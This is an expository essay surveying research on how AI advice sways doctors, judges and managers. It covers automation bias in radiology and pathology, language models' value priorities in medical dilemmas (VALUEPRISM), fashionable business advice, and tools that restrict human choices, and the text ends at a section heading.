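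Doctors commonly list alternative diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. When GPT-4 gave radiologists such a list and its top-ranked diagnosis was wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 63 to 80 percent of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. When GPT-4 showed step-by-step reasoning instead, radiologists repeated its wrong answer about 30 percent of the time. The difference doesn't prove that the list misled them, because GPT-4 made mistakes on different cases in each format, seven with the list and four with the reasoning. Radiologists may have found some of those seven cases confusing even without the list. When the researchers kept only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant benefit.

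### Measuring the pull of a suggestion

Accuracy scores show whether doctors ended up in the right place, but not how far a suggestion moved them. When the answer is a number, researchers can measure the movement with a formula called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice is 0 if the person ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it completely. If a pathologist first estimates that 20 percent of the cells in a sample are tumor cells, sees an AI estimate of 40 percent and settles on 30 percent, the weight of advice is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) = 0.5.

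The formula measures anchoring whether or not the advice was right. Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias separately, including only switches to the wrong side of 25 percent, the share of tumor cells needed for a common kind of DNA test. The table uses invented numbers to show how the two measures can differ.

| First estimate | AI's estimate | Final estimate | True share | Weight of advice | Result at the 25% line |
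|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 30% | 22% | 0.50 | right to wrong |
| 20% | 40% | 30% | 35% | 0.50 | wrong to right |
| 10% | 40% | 22% | 15% | 0.40 | right both times |
| 24% | 40% | 26% | 22% | 0.13 | right to wrong |

The first two pathologists respond to the AI in the same way, but only the first counts as a case of automation bias. The fourth also counts, even though that pathologist barely changes their assessment.

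To test the effect of time pressure, the researchers had the experts judge half of the images with a ten-second countdown. Automation bias was equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 judgments each, but the AI's weight in the experts' final answers rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown. When experts switched to a wrong answer, their average error was also larger under the countdown, at 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4, though this comparison rests on only 19 judgments in each condition.

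The weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate and negative when someone moves away from the advice. To keep scores between 0 and 1, Rosbach and colleagues also used a version that ignores direction. It divides the distance the expert moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the AI's estimate. An expert who went from 20 percent to 10 percent after seeing an AI estimate of 40 percent would score −0.5 on the original formula but 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 0.25 on this one, as if they had moved toward the AI's estimate. The experts averaged 0.51 on this version, but even an expert who ignored the AI would have had a positive score because of ordinary variation between the two sessions.

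### Experience helps, but not enough

More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. An older study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found a similar pattern with much larger effects. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made them up. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

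Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

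A tool can also mislead by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes a 2026 study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it. This is more direct evidence of harm than the other trials, because its baseline is the same readers working without AI. But the study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

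People may respond this way to advisers in general. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when it was labeled as coming from an AI as when it was labeled as coming from a human expert.

Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each AI output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. But feeling accountable could also lead doctors to follow recommendations because doing so protects them from blame, as Albright thinks Kentucky's judges do.

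### No detectable change in doctors' notes

The largest trial described here of a chatbot's effect on doctors' notes used no planted errors, and the chatbot had no detectable influence on what the doctors wrote. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called PreA with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. The researchers chose at random which patients used PreA. Those patients described their problem to it while they waited, and it then wrote a report for the specialist with a medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

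Consultations were 28.7 percent shorter for patients who used the PreA chatbot on their own, averaging 3.1 minutes rather than 4.4. If the specialists had adopted PreA's conclusions, their notes on these patients should have differed from their notes on patients who hadn't used it. The researchers trained a program to tell the two sets of notes apart, but it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in the notes on history, physical examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt PreA's content.

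The PreA trial is good evidence that specialists didn't copy the tool's report wholesale, but the trial's design made copying difficult. Specialists saw the report on the patient's phone, so they couldn't paste it into their notes, and they spent an average of 15 seconds reading it. The notes were also incomplete. For patients who used PreA, the report agreed with the specialist's notes on diagnosis in 66.7 percent of cases and on tests in 70.7 percent. The two disagreed in only 2.8 to 5.7 percent of cases, depending on the part of the notes, and in the remaining cases the specialist had written nothing to compare.

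The PreA chatbot's influence is hard to detect when it mostly suggests what the doctor would have written anyway. A few changed diagnoses might not alter the overall pattern of the notes, especially if some changes were for the better and others for the worse. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for making decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. The trial shows that doctors can use PreA's report without changing the overall pattern of their notes, but it doesn't show what they would do with a report that was wrong.

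### Why planted errors don't measure net harm

Qazi's trial shows that trained physicians are susceptible to bad advice. Whether an AI tool does more harm than good also depends on how often its advice is bad and how well doctors would do without it.

Let a be a doctor's accuracy with right suggestions, b their accuracy with wrong ones, p their accuracy with no suggestions, and q the share of suggestions that are wrong. Accuracy with the tool is then (1 − q)a + qb. The tool reduces the doctor's overall accuracy when this falls below p, which happens when q is greater than (a − p) ÷ (a − b).

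In Qazi's results, the physicians' top diagnosis was right about 90 percent of the time when the tool's suggestion was right and about 62 percent of the time when it was wrong, assuming that the unmodified suggestions were right. Nobody measured how often the physicians would have been right without the tool. If they would have been right 75 percent of the time, the tool would improve their accuracy unless more than about half of its suggestions were wrong. If they would have been right 85 percent of the time, the tool would reduce their accuracy once more than about 18 percent of its suggestions were wrong. Planting errors in half of the cases is an efficient way to estimate accuracy after wrong suggestions, but it doesn't show how often a real tool is wrong. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which doctors would not do.

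In breast screening, an experiment and a clinical trial gave very different pictures of AI advice. Dratsch's radiologists did very poorly when the suggestions were wrong, as they were in 30 percent of the test. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, screening with a real AI system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screenings was no worse. The Swedish radiologists may have been just as susceptible to bad advice, but the system evidently gave enough good advice to make up for it.

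Following advice is also reasonable when the adviser is right more often. Suppose a doctor is right in 70 percent of cases and an AI in 90 percent, and that their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases, only the AI will be right in about 27, and only the doctor in about 7. A doctor who can't tell these cases apart should side with the AI. Now suppose a researcher secretly makes half of the AI's suggestions wrong. Only the AI will be right in about 15 cases, and only the doctor in about 35. Siding with the AI now leads to more mistakes, but a doctor who doesn't know about the change is no less rational for doing it.

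This defense doesn't excuse ignoring a test result that plainly contradicts the suggestion. It is also weaker because doctors and AI often struggle with the same cases, so their mistakes are not really independent. But it explains why telling doctors to trust themselves more could lower their accuracy. In the earlier Pakistani trial, the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Medical Economics reports on an essay in the medical journal JAMA arguing that when AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms the two together.

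However, short trials can miss harms that develop slowly. Sánchez describes a study of experienced doctors in four Polish clinics who started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. They found a precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without it in the three months after. Other changes over those months could explain the drop. If the AI caused it, doctors who rely on such tools may gradually become less able to tell when to override them.

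### When there is no right answer

Researchers can deliberately suggest a wrong diagnosis to doctors because there is a right one. When a patient is deciding whether better mobility is worth a month of pain, neither the patient nor the doctor advising them has a correct answer to check against.

Even diagnostic studies contain some value judgments. For the pathologists, overestimating the tumor cells in a sample is generally a more serious mistake than underestimating them, because it can lead a lab to trust a false negative result and a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. Qazi's scoring gave two points for a "completely correct" next step, although deciding whether to order another scan means weighing what it might find against its cost and delay.

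The problem is larger in studies of treatment. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 92 physicians worked through five complex cases that required balancing testing, treatment and risk. Those with GPT-4 scored significantly better by the experts' standard, which is evidence that GPT-4 moved them toward choices experts prefer. But a patient who dreads a risky test might reasonably prefer a different choice, and a physician who respected that preference could lose points.

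Researchers could measure how much a suggestion influences a tradeoff by varying the suggestion instead of planting a mistake. For the same patient with a painful knee, half of the doctors could see a recommendation for surgery and half a recommendation for exercise. If 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second chose surgery, the recommendation would have shifted the share choosing surgery by 20 percentage points, even though neither option was wrong.

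A wrong suggestion might sway doctors more when it concerns a tradeoff than when it concerns a diagnosis. Doctors who doubt a diagnosis can look for a lab result that contradicts it, but no test can show that a patient should accept more pain for more mobility. The effect might instead be weaker, because people may hold their values more firmly than their guesses about a tissue sample. Judges in Virginia, for example, kept being lenient toward young defendants with high risk scores.

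The argument for deferring to a better adviser is weaker, though, when a decision depends on the patient's preferences. If an AI gets 90 percent of diagnoses right, that is a reason to trust its diagnoses somewhat, but it isn't evidence that the AI can predict how much pain a particular patient would accept. Adding more models wouldn't fix this. Even if all three models behind the traffic light rated surgery as the best treatment with full confidence, the patient could still have good reason to refuse it.

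## Which values language models favor in medical and business dilemmas

Language models can recommend a treatment even when the choice depends on the patient's values. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 medical dilemmas to 12 language models and 25 US physicians, then inferred the values behind the recommendations. They call the test VALUEPRISM.

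In one dilemma, a baby born at 25 weeks has been on a ventilator for two days and has severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. She could survive, possibly with severe disabilities. The physician can recommend continuing intensive care or removing the breathing tube and keeping her comfortable. Her parents want treatment to continue, but several clinicians think intensive care has become disproportionate. The law and the hospital allow either course.

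### From recommendations to weights

VALUEPRISM uses four values from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly, including other patients). The framework they come from deliberately doesn't rank them. GPT-5.2 drafted the dilemmas from published cases. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60 and edited about half the rest.

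For each option, the researchers recorded whether it promotes a value (+1), violates it (−1) or doesn't affect it (0). Neither option could score higher than the other on every value. The models and the physicians on the panel never saw these scores.

One case asks whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharge them. The hold promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence and violates autonomy and justice. Suppose that discharge has the opposite tags. Subtracting the tags for discharge from the tags for the hold gives a difference of +2 for beneficence and nonmaleficence, and −2 for autonomy and justice. The formula for any case is:

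log-odds of choosing option 1 = sum of (weight × difference) over the four values

A computer finds the four weights that best fit a decision-maker's choices across all 50 cases. If a model keeps recommending what is medically best over what the patient wants, its weight for beneficence will be higher than its weight for autonomy.

The researchers convert the weights into shares that add up to 100 percent. GPT-5.2's shares are 68 percent for beneficence, 14 for justice, 12 for nonmaleficence and 6 for autonomy. Reversing the conversion gives weights of 0.63, 0.22, 0.18 and 0, in the same order. Autonomy can be set to 0 because the four differences in this case add up to zero, so only the gaps between the weights matter. For the psychiatric case, the log-odds of recommending the hold are 2 × 0.63 + 2 × 0.18 − 2 × 0 − 2 × 0.22 = 1.18, which is a 76 percent chance.

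The table repeats the calculation for several of the published profiles.

| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice | Calculated chance of recommending the hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 44% | 29% | 15% | 13% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 36% | 22% | 11% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21% | 22% | 53% | 5% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 68% | 12% | 14% | 76% |
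| DeepSeek Chat | 29% | 16% | 11% | 45% | 26% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 have very different value profiles but are almost equally likely to recommend the hold. One model's recommendation rests mainly on avoiding harm and the other's on doing good, and both values favor the hold in this case.

The shares also make differences look larger than they are in practice. GPT-5.2's share for beneficence is 11 times its share for autonomy. But when one option promotes beneficence, the other promotes autonomy and nothing else is at stake, the formula gives GPT-5.2 a 65 percent chance of choosing beneficence, which is still substantially higher than the 47 percent for the pooled physicians.

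### The same answer ten times

Chandak and colleagues asked each model about each case ten times, at a setting that allows its answers to vary. The typical model gave the same recommendation in at least nine of the ten trials in 82 percent of cases. Physicians disagreed far more with each other. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option had the support of more than 70 percent of the panel. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians most.

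The models usually discussed values on both sides before making a recommendation, though they gave more space to the side they chose. Because the answers discuss both sides, a patient reading one might not guess that the models can reach the same conclusion nearly every time.

The fitted weights also can't fully explain this consistency. The formula gives GPT-5.2 a 76 percent chance of recommending the hold, but these models usually recommend the same option ten times out of ten. Something besides the four tags must be determining many of the choices, perhaps a medical detail or something as trivial as the order of the options.

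### Do the models fall within the physicians' range?

Physicians' profiles varied widely, with one giving autonomy a share of 81 percent and another 17 percent. The researchers measured how far each physician's profile was from the pooled profile of the other physicians, and how far each model's was from the pooled profile of the whole panel. Eight of the 12 models were closer to the panel than the most unusual 5 percent of physicians were to their peers. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) all gave autonomy much less weight than the panel did.

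The finding that most models fall within the physicians' range is uncertain because each physician answered each case only once. Chance therefore has a large effect on individual profiles and makes physicians look more varied than they are. When the researchers used a statistical model that allows for this, eight of the 12 language models had at least an 88 percent probability of being outside the range.

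In the published profiles, all 12 models gave autonomy a smaller share than the median physician did, a pattern the overall distance doesn't show. Six models gave it a smaller share than any physician on the panel, and 17 of the 25 physicians gave it a larger share than any model. Since every case states what the patient or the patient's family wants, this suggests that the models were more likely than most of these physicians to recommend something else.

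Newer versions may behave differently. When the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, autonomy's share had doubled to 12 percent, and the model fell just inside the physicians' range when measured by the original method. It was even more consistent than GPT-5.2, giving nearly unanimous answers in 46 of the 50 cases.

### Many patients, one set of weights

Chandak and colleagues warn that a single model in wide use would spread its priorities to very many patients. Suppose 1,000 patients face a dilemma that splits physicians 55 to 45. If each patient asks a different physician, about 550 will hear one recommendation and 450 the other, but if they all ask the same model, nearly all will probably hear the same recommendation.

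The warning is plausible, but the comparison is too generous to physicians. Differences among doctors don't help patients if the advice they get depends on who is on duty. The study itself cites research on regional differences in US health spending, which found that physicians' beliefs about treatment explained more of the variation than patients' preferences did. Patients need advice that varies with what they want. A model could match the 55–45 split by choosing at random, but that would be no improvement, because patients with the same wishes would get different advice for no reason.

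The researchers tested whether the models' advice responds to the values in a case. They reworded the value-laden parts of each case and, separately, reversed them, for example by changing which treatment the patient preferred. Three models departed from their usual recommendation in 3 percent of trials when nothing had changed, in fewer than 9 percent after rewording, and in 23 percent after a reversal. So the models do respond to values, but they usually kept their recommendation even after a reversal. That may often have been right, since other considerations stayed the same and not every reversal concerned the patient's wishes. No physicians took this part of the test, so there is no way to tell whether 23 percent is low.

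The warning therefore seems strongest for patients who reveal little about themselves, because the model can then rely only on its usual priorities. It also depends on people following the advice, which the study didn't measure. The bail and pathology studies suggest that many would follow it some of the time.

Using several models would help less than their different profiles suggest. Pairs of models agreed on 60 to 92 percent of cases, while pairs of physicians agreed on 38 to 82 percent, though part of that difference may come from comparing each model's majority answer with a physician's single answer. Chandak and colleagues discuss a jury of models and point out that choosing its members is a value judgment. The 12 models' average share for autonomy is 16 percent, so a jury of them would poorly represent a patient who cares most about making their own decisions.

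When many people use the same model, an update can also change the advice they all get at once, whereas physicians change their minds at different times. The usual recommendation changed in 6 of the 50 cases between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Two options and disputed tags

Real patients and doctors can often wait, get more information or try a treatment for a week. VALUEPRISM rules these out so that everyone answers the same question. In the case of the premature baby, the text specifies that a time-limited trial isn't feasible. The test therefore measures what models recommend when compromise is impossible, and doesn't show whether they would have looked for one. Without the instruction to choose, the models still picked one of the two options in about 99 percent of their answers, but they were still given only those two options.

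The order of the options may also affect the results. Columbia Business School describes research in which AI models chose the first option listed 63 percent of the time across 5,447 prompts, compared with the 50 percent expected from an unbiased model. Averaging over shuffled versions almost eliminated the bias. VALUEPRISM randomized the order when the researchers built each case, which should keep order from favoring any particular value. But the models apparently saw the same order in all ten repetitions, so a model that leaned toward the first option would look consistent for a reason unrelated to medicine or ethics. Repeating the test with the options swapped would show how much of the consistency depends on their order.

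The tags are also open to dispute. Someone might see nothing unjust in holding a psychiatric patient who is in danger. If the hold were tagged as neutral on justice, the same recommendation from a model would no longer appear to sacrifice justice. When eight physicians retagged the cases without seeing the original tags, any two of them agreed 59 percent of the time. Most of their disagreements were about whether a value was at stake rather than which option it favored.

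With the new tags, only 6 of the 12 models kept the same top value, and only 2 kept all four values in the same order. The ranking of models by their distance from the physicians held up better, as expected, because a questionable tag affects the estimates for both models and physicians. "GPT-5.2 differs more from these physicians than Gemini 3 Pro does" is therefore a safer conclusion than "GPT-5.2 puts beneficence first." The physicians were unpaid volunteers, recruited mainly through academic medical centers, and may not be typical of US doctors.

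### Fashionable answers to business questions

Managers also ask chat assistants about choices with no single right answer. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, tested models on seven common tensions in business strategy. Two were whether a company should stand out from competitors (differentiation) or sell a standard product cheaply (commoditization), and whether it should use technology to help workers (augmentation) or replace them (automation). The other five were whether to favor the long or short term, collaboration or competition, radical or incremental change, central or local control, and exploring new opportunities or exploiting existing strengths.

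Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* that the researchers ran about 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They varied the type of company, from start-ups to conglomerates, and the prompt, from open questions to requests for pros and cons. If the models were responding to each company's situation, their choices should have varied with it.

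The models favored differentiation, augmentation and the long term almost regardless of the company. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary of the study, notes that the models differed clearly from one another on only one tension. ChatGPT tended to favor exploring new opportunities, while others leaned more toward exploiting existing strengths.

Romasanta and colleagues found that better prompts and more context had limited effects. Weekly AI Marketing Brief's *Your AI Has a Strategic Opinion. It's Just Not a Good One* reports that detailed company information shifted recommendations by only about 11 percent. This figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a marketing newsletter that doesn't specify whether it means percentage points or a relative change.

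A consistent preference can be reasonable. If most companies do better by planning for the long term, a good adviser will usually recommend it. The preference becomes a problem when a model sticks to it despite facts that should change the recommendation, such as a company being three months from running out of cash. The researchers attribute the preference to the models' training text, in which "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" sounds like failure. If they are right, the wording of the options matters a great deal, because the same strategy can be described as "commoditizing" a product, which few executives would set out to do, or as selling at the lowest price, which many have tried.

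When the researchers didn't force a choice, the models often recommended both sides at once. This apparent compromise can fail, because a company that tries to be both distinctive and cheapest may lack the money to do either well. Testing a tool properly would require both forced choices and open questions, since a forced choice hides a model's willingness to compromise and an open question can let it avoid the tradeoff.

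Other evidence suggests that context can matter more than this. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) found that assigning models an organizational culture substantially changed their answers to environmental and social questions. For instance, models given a competitive, results-driven culture were more skeptical that sustainability was compatible with performance.

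The two studies' results may differ because describing a company's culture specifies its values, while calling it a start-up specifies only what kind of company it is. The medical results fit this explanation, since reversing a value changed the models' answers more than rewording it did. But models may not apply stated values sensibly. In the study that described company cultures, the competitive culture also made models agree more strongly that a company should prioritize being ethical and socially responsible, which seems inconsistent with their skeptical responses about sustainability.

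Identical advice may do a different kind of harm in business than in medicine. A knee operation doesn't benefit a patient less because 1,000 others chose it, but if every company in a market tries to be distinctive in the same way, none of them will be. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) describes a Wharton study in which individuals who used ChatGPT produced stronger ideas, but groups who used it converged on similar ones. The study concerned ideas rather than priorities, but in both cases advice that is good for each person who receives it can become worse once everyone has it.

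### Watson for Oncology and hidden values

Ethicists were debating the values inside medical software before chat assistants existed. In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) used the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, to argue that such systems can undermine shared decision-making. In shared decision-making, the doctor contributes medical knowledge and the patient contributes goals and values. If the system's value judgments are fixed and hidden, medicine risks returning to a time when doctors decided what was best for their patients.

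Suppose a tool ranks two treatments by survival. The aggressive one, ranked first, gives a patient 24 months on average, all with serious side effects. The milder one gives 18 months in reasonable health. Let h be the value to the patient of a month with side effects, where a healthy month is worth 1. The aggressive treatment is worth 24h and the milder one 18, so the aggressive treatment is better only if h is more than 0.75. Ranking by survival amounts to setting h to 1, as if side effects didn't matter. Nobody asked the patient how much side effects matter to them, and they have no reason to suspect that a medical ranking includes this judgment.

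In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, published in the same journal, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied that McDougall confuses AI in general with machine learning, overlooks machine learning's potential to personalize medicine, and fails to distinguish giving advice from making a decision.

Personalization is only a partial answer, because it can improve the survival prediction without revealing the patient's own h. For example, data from thousands of similar patients might show that this patient would survive 30 months with the aggressive treatment instead of 24, which would lower the break-even value of h from 0.75 to 0.6.

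Di Nucci is right that advice isn't a decision, and Watson's recommendation left the doctor and patient free to choose something else. But the Kentucky judges were also free to ignore their new recommendation, and it still changed what many of them did. A patient who doesn't know that the ranking ignores side effects is in a worse position to depart from it than a judge who disagrees with the legislature.

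Jasper Debrabander and Heidi Mertes revisited the dispute in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*. Drawing on the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's account of rational autonomy, they argue that the way Watson presents its results can affect a patient's autonomy. Presentation seems the more useful thing to examine, because patients can hardly apply their own values to a decision if the screen doesn't show that values are involved. The tool in the example could keep its ranking and do much less harm by labeling it "ranked by length of survival only."

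### What a value-flexible tool would have to do

McDougall proposes making such systems "value-flexible" rather than having doctors avoid them. Value-flexible AI would respond to each patient's values and treatment goals, and might support shared decisions better than current practice does by prompting patients to think about what they want.

The tool would have to find out what the patient values, but it would rarely need an exact number. In the cancer example, it only needs to establish whether the patient values a month with side effects at more or less than three-quarters of a healthy one. It could describe a typical month of each treatment, have the patient choose between them, and show that the recommendation changes at 0.75. A patient whose value is far from 0.75 can be fairly confident in the answer, while one whose value is close to it knows that the treatments are about equally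 good by their own standards and may want to talk to someone.

It would also have to keep its predictions separate from the patient's values. If a patient says they dread side effects, the milder treatment should move up the ranking, but the 24-month estimate for the aggressive one should stay the same. A chat assistant could easily mix the two by describing the aggressive treatment as less effective to a patient who seems not to want it, who would then get the recommendation they wanted for a false reason.

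Whether current models can adapt like this is an open question. Chandak and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that models are hard to steer away from their usual values, and they left their own test to future work. Researchers could start with the study's 50 cases, telling a model that the patient cares most about independence and checking whether the fitted weight for autonomy rises.

Patients shouldn't control every weight. Several fields that VALUEPRISM covers, such as organ transplants and critical care, involve treatments that other people also need. A patient can decide how much their own pain matters, but not how much a stranger's claim to the same liver matters. A psychiatric patient also can't cancel an involuntary hold by giving autonomy a weight of 100 percent. A value-flexible tool would need some weights that patients set and others that someone else sets, which patients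 can see but not change.

A hospital could check much of this before buying a tool. It could enter the same case twice, changing only what the patient wants, and see whether the recommendation changes while the predictions stay the same. It could then enter cases that don't mention the patient's values to find out whose values the tool uses by default.

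## Tools that narrow the options or withhold a recommendation

Judges in Kentucky, doctors in Pakistan and ICE officers could all reject what their tools suggested. Some researchers have built software that limits that freedom by blocking the options it rates poorly. Others have built software that gives evidence about the options but doesn't recommend one.

### Blocking bad moves in a firefighting game

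Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested a tool that blocks options in a computer game about a forest fire. The player sees a grid of 100 tiles, some healthy, some burning and some burnt. Each turn, the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire may then spread from the others to nearby healthy tiles. The score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

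An AI agent, a program trained to play the game on its own, first scores each burning tile by how useful it would be to put that one out next. The tool then works in four steps:

1. It rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0.
2. It adds a small random boost to every score except the best.
3. It keeps the best action and any other action whose boosted score is within a distance ε of the best. The designer sets ε (the Greek letter epsilon) somewhere between 0 and 1.
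4. The player picks from the actions that remain, called the action set. The other burning tiles look faded, and the player can't select them.

Suppose four tiles have rescaled scores of 1, 0.95, 0.7 and 0. Ignoring the boost, the player can choose between two tiles if ε is 0.1 and among three if it is 0.4. If ε is 0, the player can only make the agent's highest-scoring move. If it is 1, all four tiles are available and the player decides without help from the tool.

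Because the first step rescales the scores, a hopeless option can affect the others, as it did with the clinic's treatment plans. Raw scores of 10, 9 and 8 become 1, 0.5 and 0, so an ε of 0.25 leaves only the first action. If a fourth action scores 0, the same three scores become 1, 0.9 and 0.8, and all three actions stay.

A middle value of ε can beat both extremes because the agent and the player make different mistakes. As an invented example, suppose the agent's top-ranked move is right 80 percent of the time, and a player choosing among all the moves is right 65 percent of the time. If the agent's top two moves include the right one 95 percent of the time, and the player picks it in 85 percent of those cases, the player will be right about 81 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.85).

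Nobody can calculate the best ε in advance, because it depends on how people play, so the researchers' method finds it by trial. It splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and has people play a few games at the midpoint of each half, 0.25 and 0.75. It discards a half if its average result trails the best average by more than a set margin. It then splits what remains and repeats the test with four times as many games per midpoint and half the margin.

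The random boost makes this search possible. Without it, a tiny change in ε could let a new action into the set and make the average result jump. Straitouri and colleagues prove that with the boost, the average changes only gradually as ε changes. A very poor result at one midpoint is therefore also evidence against nearby values of ε.

In the experiment, 1,600 people recruited online played ten games each, with many values of ε. Those playing at the best value, around 0.1, did 29.65 percent better on average than people playing without help, and 2.31 percent better than the agent.

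The second figure is more interesting because the agent was already much better than unaided people. Letting the agent play alone would have produced roughly nine-tenths of the improvement. The researchers also used the same games to pick the best ε and to measure its lead, which tends to exaggerate a small lead, although several values of ε beat both the people and the agent. The result is still impressive, since people working with an AI that outperforms them often do worse than the AI alone. Here the players didn't have to judge when to trust the agent, because the tool had already removed the moves it rated worst.

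### One, two, four or six ways to save a drone

*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) examined how such restrictions affect the person choosing. In the study, 274 people watched ten videos of a simulated delivery drone, each ending in an emergency such as a low battery or strong wind. The screen then showed six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately, and participants had seven seconds to choose one. Depending on the participant's group, the software left six, four, two or only one of the actions available and grayed out the rest. In each of the first nine emergencies, exactly one action would save the drone, and the software never blocked it, but no action could save the drone in the tenth.

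Participants who could select only one action had little chance of making a mistake. They were more accurate and faster than every other group, but they felt less autonomous. They also found the task less meaningful than participants with two or six actions did. The differences in felt autonomy and meaningfulness grew over the session, while motivation did not differ significantly. The table gives average ratings on a 1-to-7 scale after the ninth emergency, calculated from the study's fitted results.

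| Selectable actions | Felt autonomy | Meaningfulness | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.17 | 4.72 | 4.94 |
| Two | 4.81 | 5.18 | 5.26 |
| Four | 4.82 | 5.27 | 5.34 |
| Six | 5.05 | 5.43 | 5.14 |

Cutting the choice from six actions to four or two did not significantly improve accuracy. In a later version of the study, *AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) call it surprising that only the most extreme restriction helped. The likely explanation is that the researchers left available the incorrect actions that people in an earlier study had picked most often. Blocking an action that hardly anyone would choose prevents few mistakes. In the fire game, by contrast, the agent blocked moves according to how bad it estimated them to be, including ones that tempted players.

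The software in the drone study also made no errors. If it had sometimes grayed out the only action that worked, people who could select only one action would have crashed each time, however well they understood the emergency.

People felt much more autonomous when they could select from two actions rather than one, even though the second action would have crashed the drone. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering pseudo-choices. For example, a clinic's software could list one serious treatment and one that no sensible patient would accept, and the patient might still feel in charge. Asking people whether they feel in control is therefore a poor test of whether they have real authority.

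Among participants who had a choice, each extra point of felt autonomy was associated with about 5 percentage points more accuracy. But participants rated their autonomy after learning whether they had saved the drone, so success may have made them feel more autonomous. The motivation result is also weak evidence about real jobs, because participants used the system for only about ten minutes.

### When people disagree about the score

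The players in the fire game all wanted to save as many tiles as possible, and the people flying the drone all wanted to avoid a crash. Restricting options is much harder to defend when people want different things.

In the clinic example, the aggressive plan scores 10 for effectiveness and 0 for comfort, the gentle plan scores 0 and 10, and the compromise scores 4 and 4. If the designer weights effectiveness at 0.7 and comfort at 0.3, the totals are 7, 3 and 4, which rescale to 1, 0 and 0.25. With ε at 0.1, as in the fire game, the patient can choose only the aggressive plan. The compromise becomes available when ε reaches 0.75, and the gentle plan when it reaches 1. With equal weights, the totals are 5, 5 and 4, so the tool removes the compromise first. With an ordinary ranking, the patient could still ask for the lowest-ranked plan.

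Searching for the best ε would make this worse. Suppose the tool starts by offering every plan, and a third of patients choose the gentle one because they care most about comfort. The designer's formula gives those patients a score of 3 instead of 7, which lowers the average from 7 to about 5.7. The search would then select a smaller ε because it gives a better average, and the tool would stop offering the gentle plan. A lower score in the fire game means that somebody made a worse move or had bad luck, but here it can mean only that a patient disagrees with the designer about comfort. The method treats both cases the same way.

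This is why the 2.31 percent improvement isn't evidence that action sets would help people choose a treatment, a school or a prison sentence. The experiment shows that people can do better with software designed for the same goal they have, but it doesn't test what happens when the software is designed for the wrong goal or when there are several reasonable goals. Straitouri and colleagues want the method to account for safety and fairness before anyone uses it for high-stakes decisions.

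A clinic could ask each patient how they weigh the tradeoffs before narrowing the list. That would help, but the patient would then depend on the tool to represent those preferences accurately, and couldn't correct an error by choosing an option it had removed. Blocking is easiest to justify for options that every patient would reject, such as a drug that would give them a severe allergic reaction.

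### Evidence instead of a recommendation

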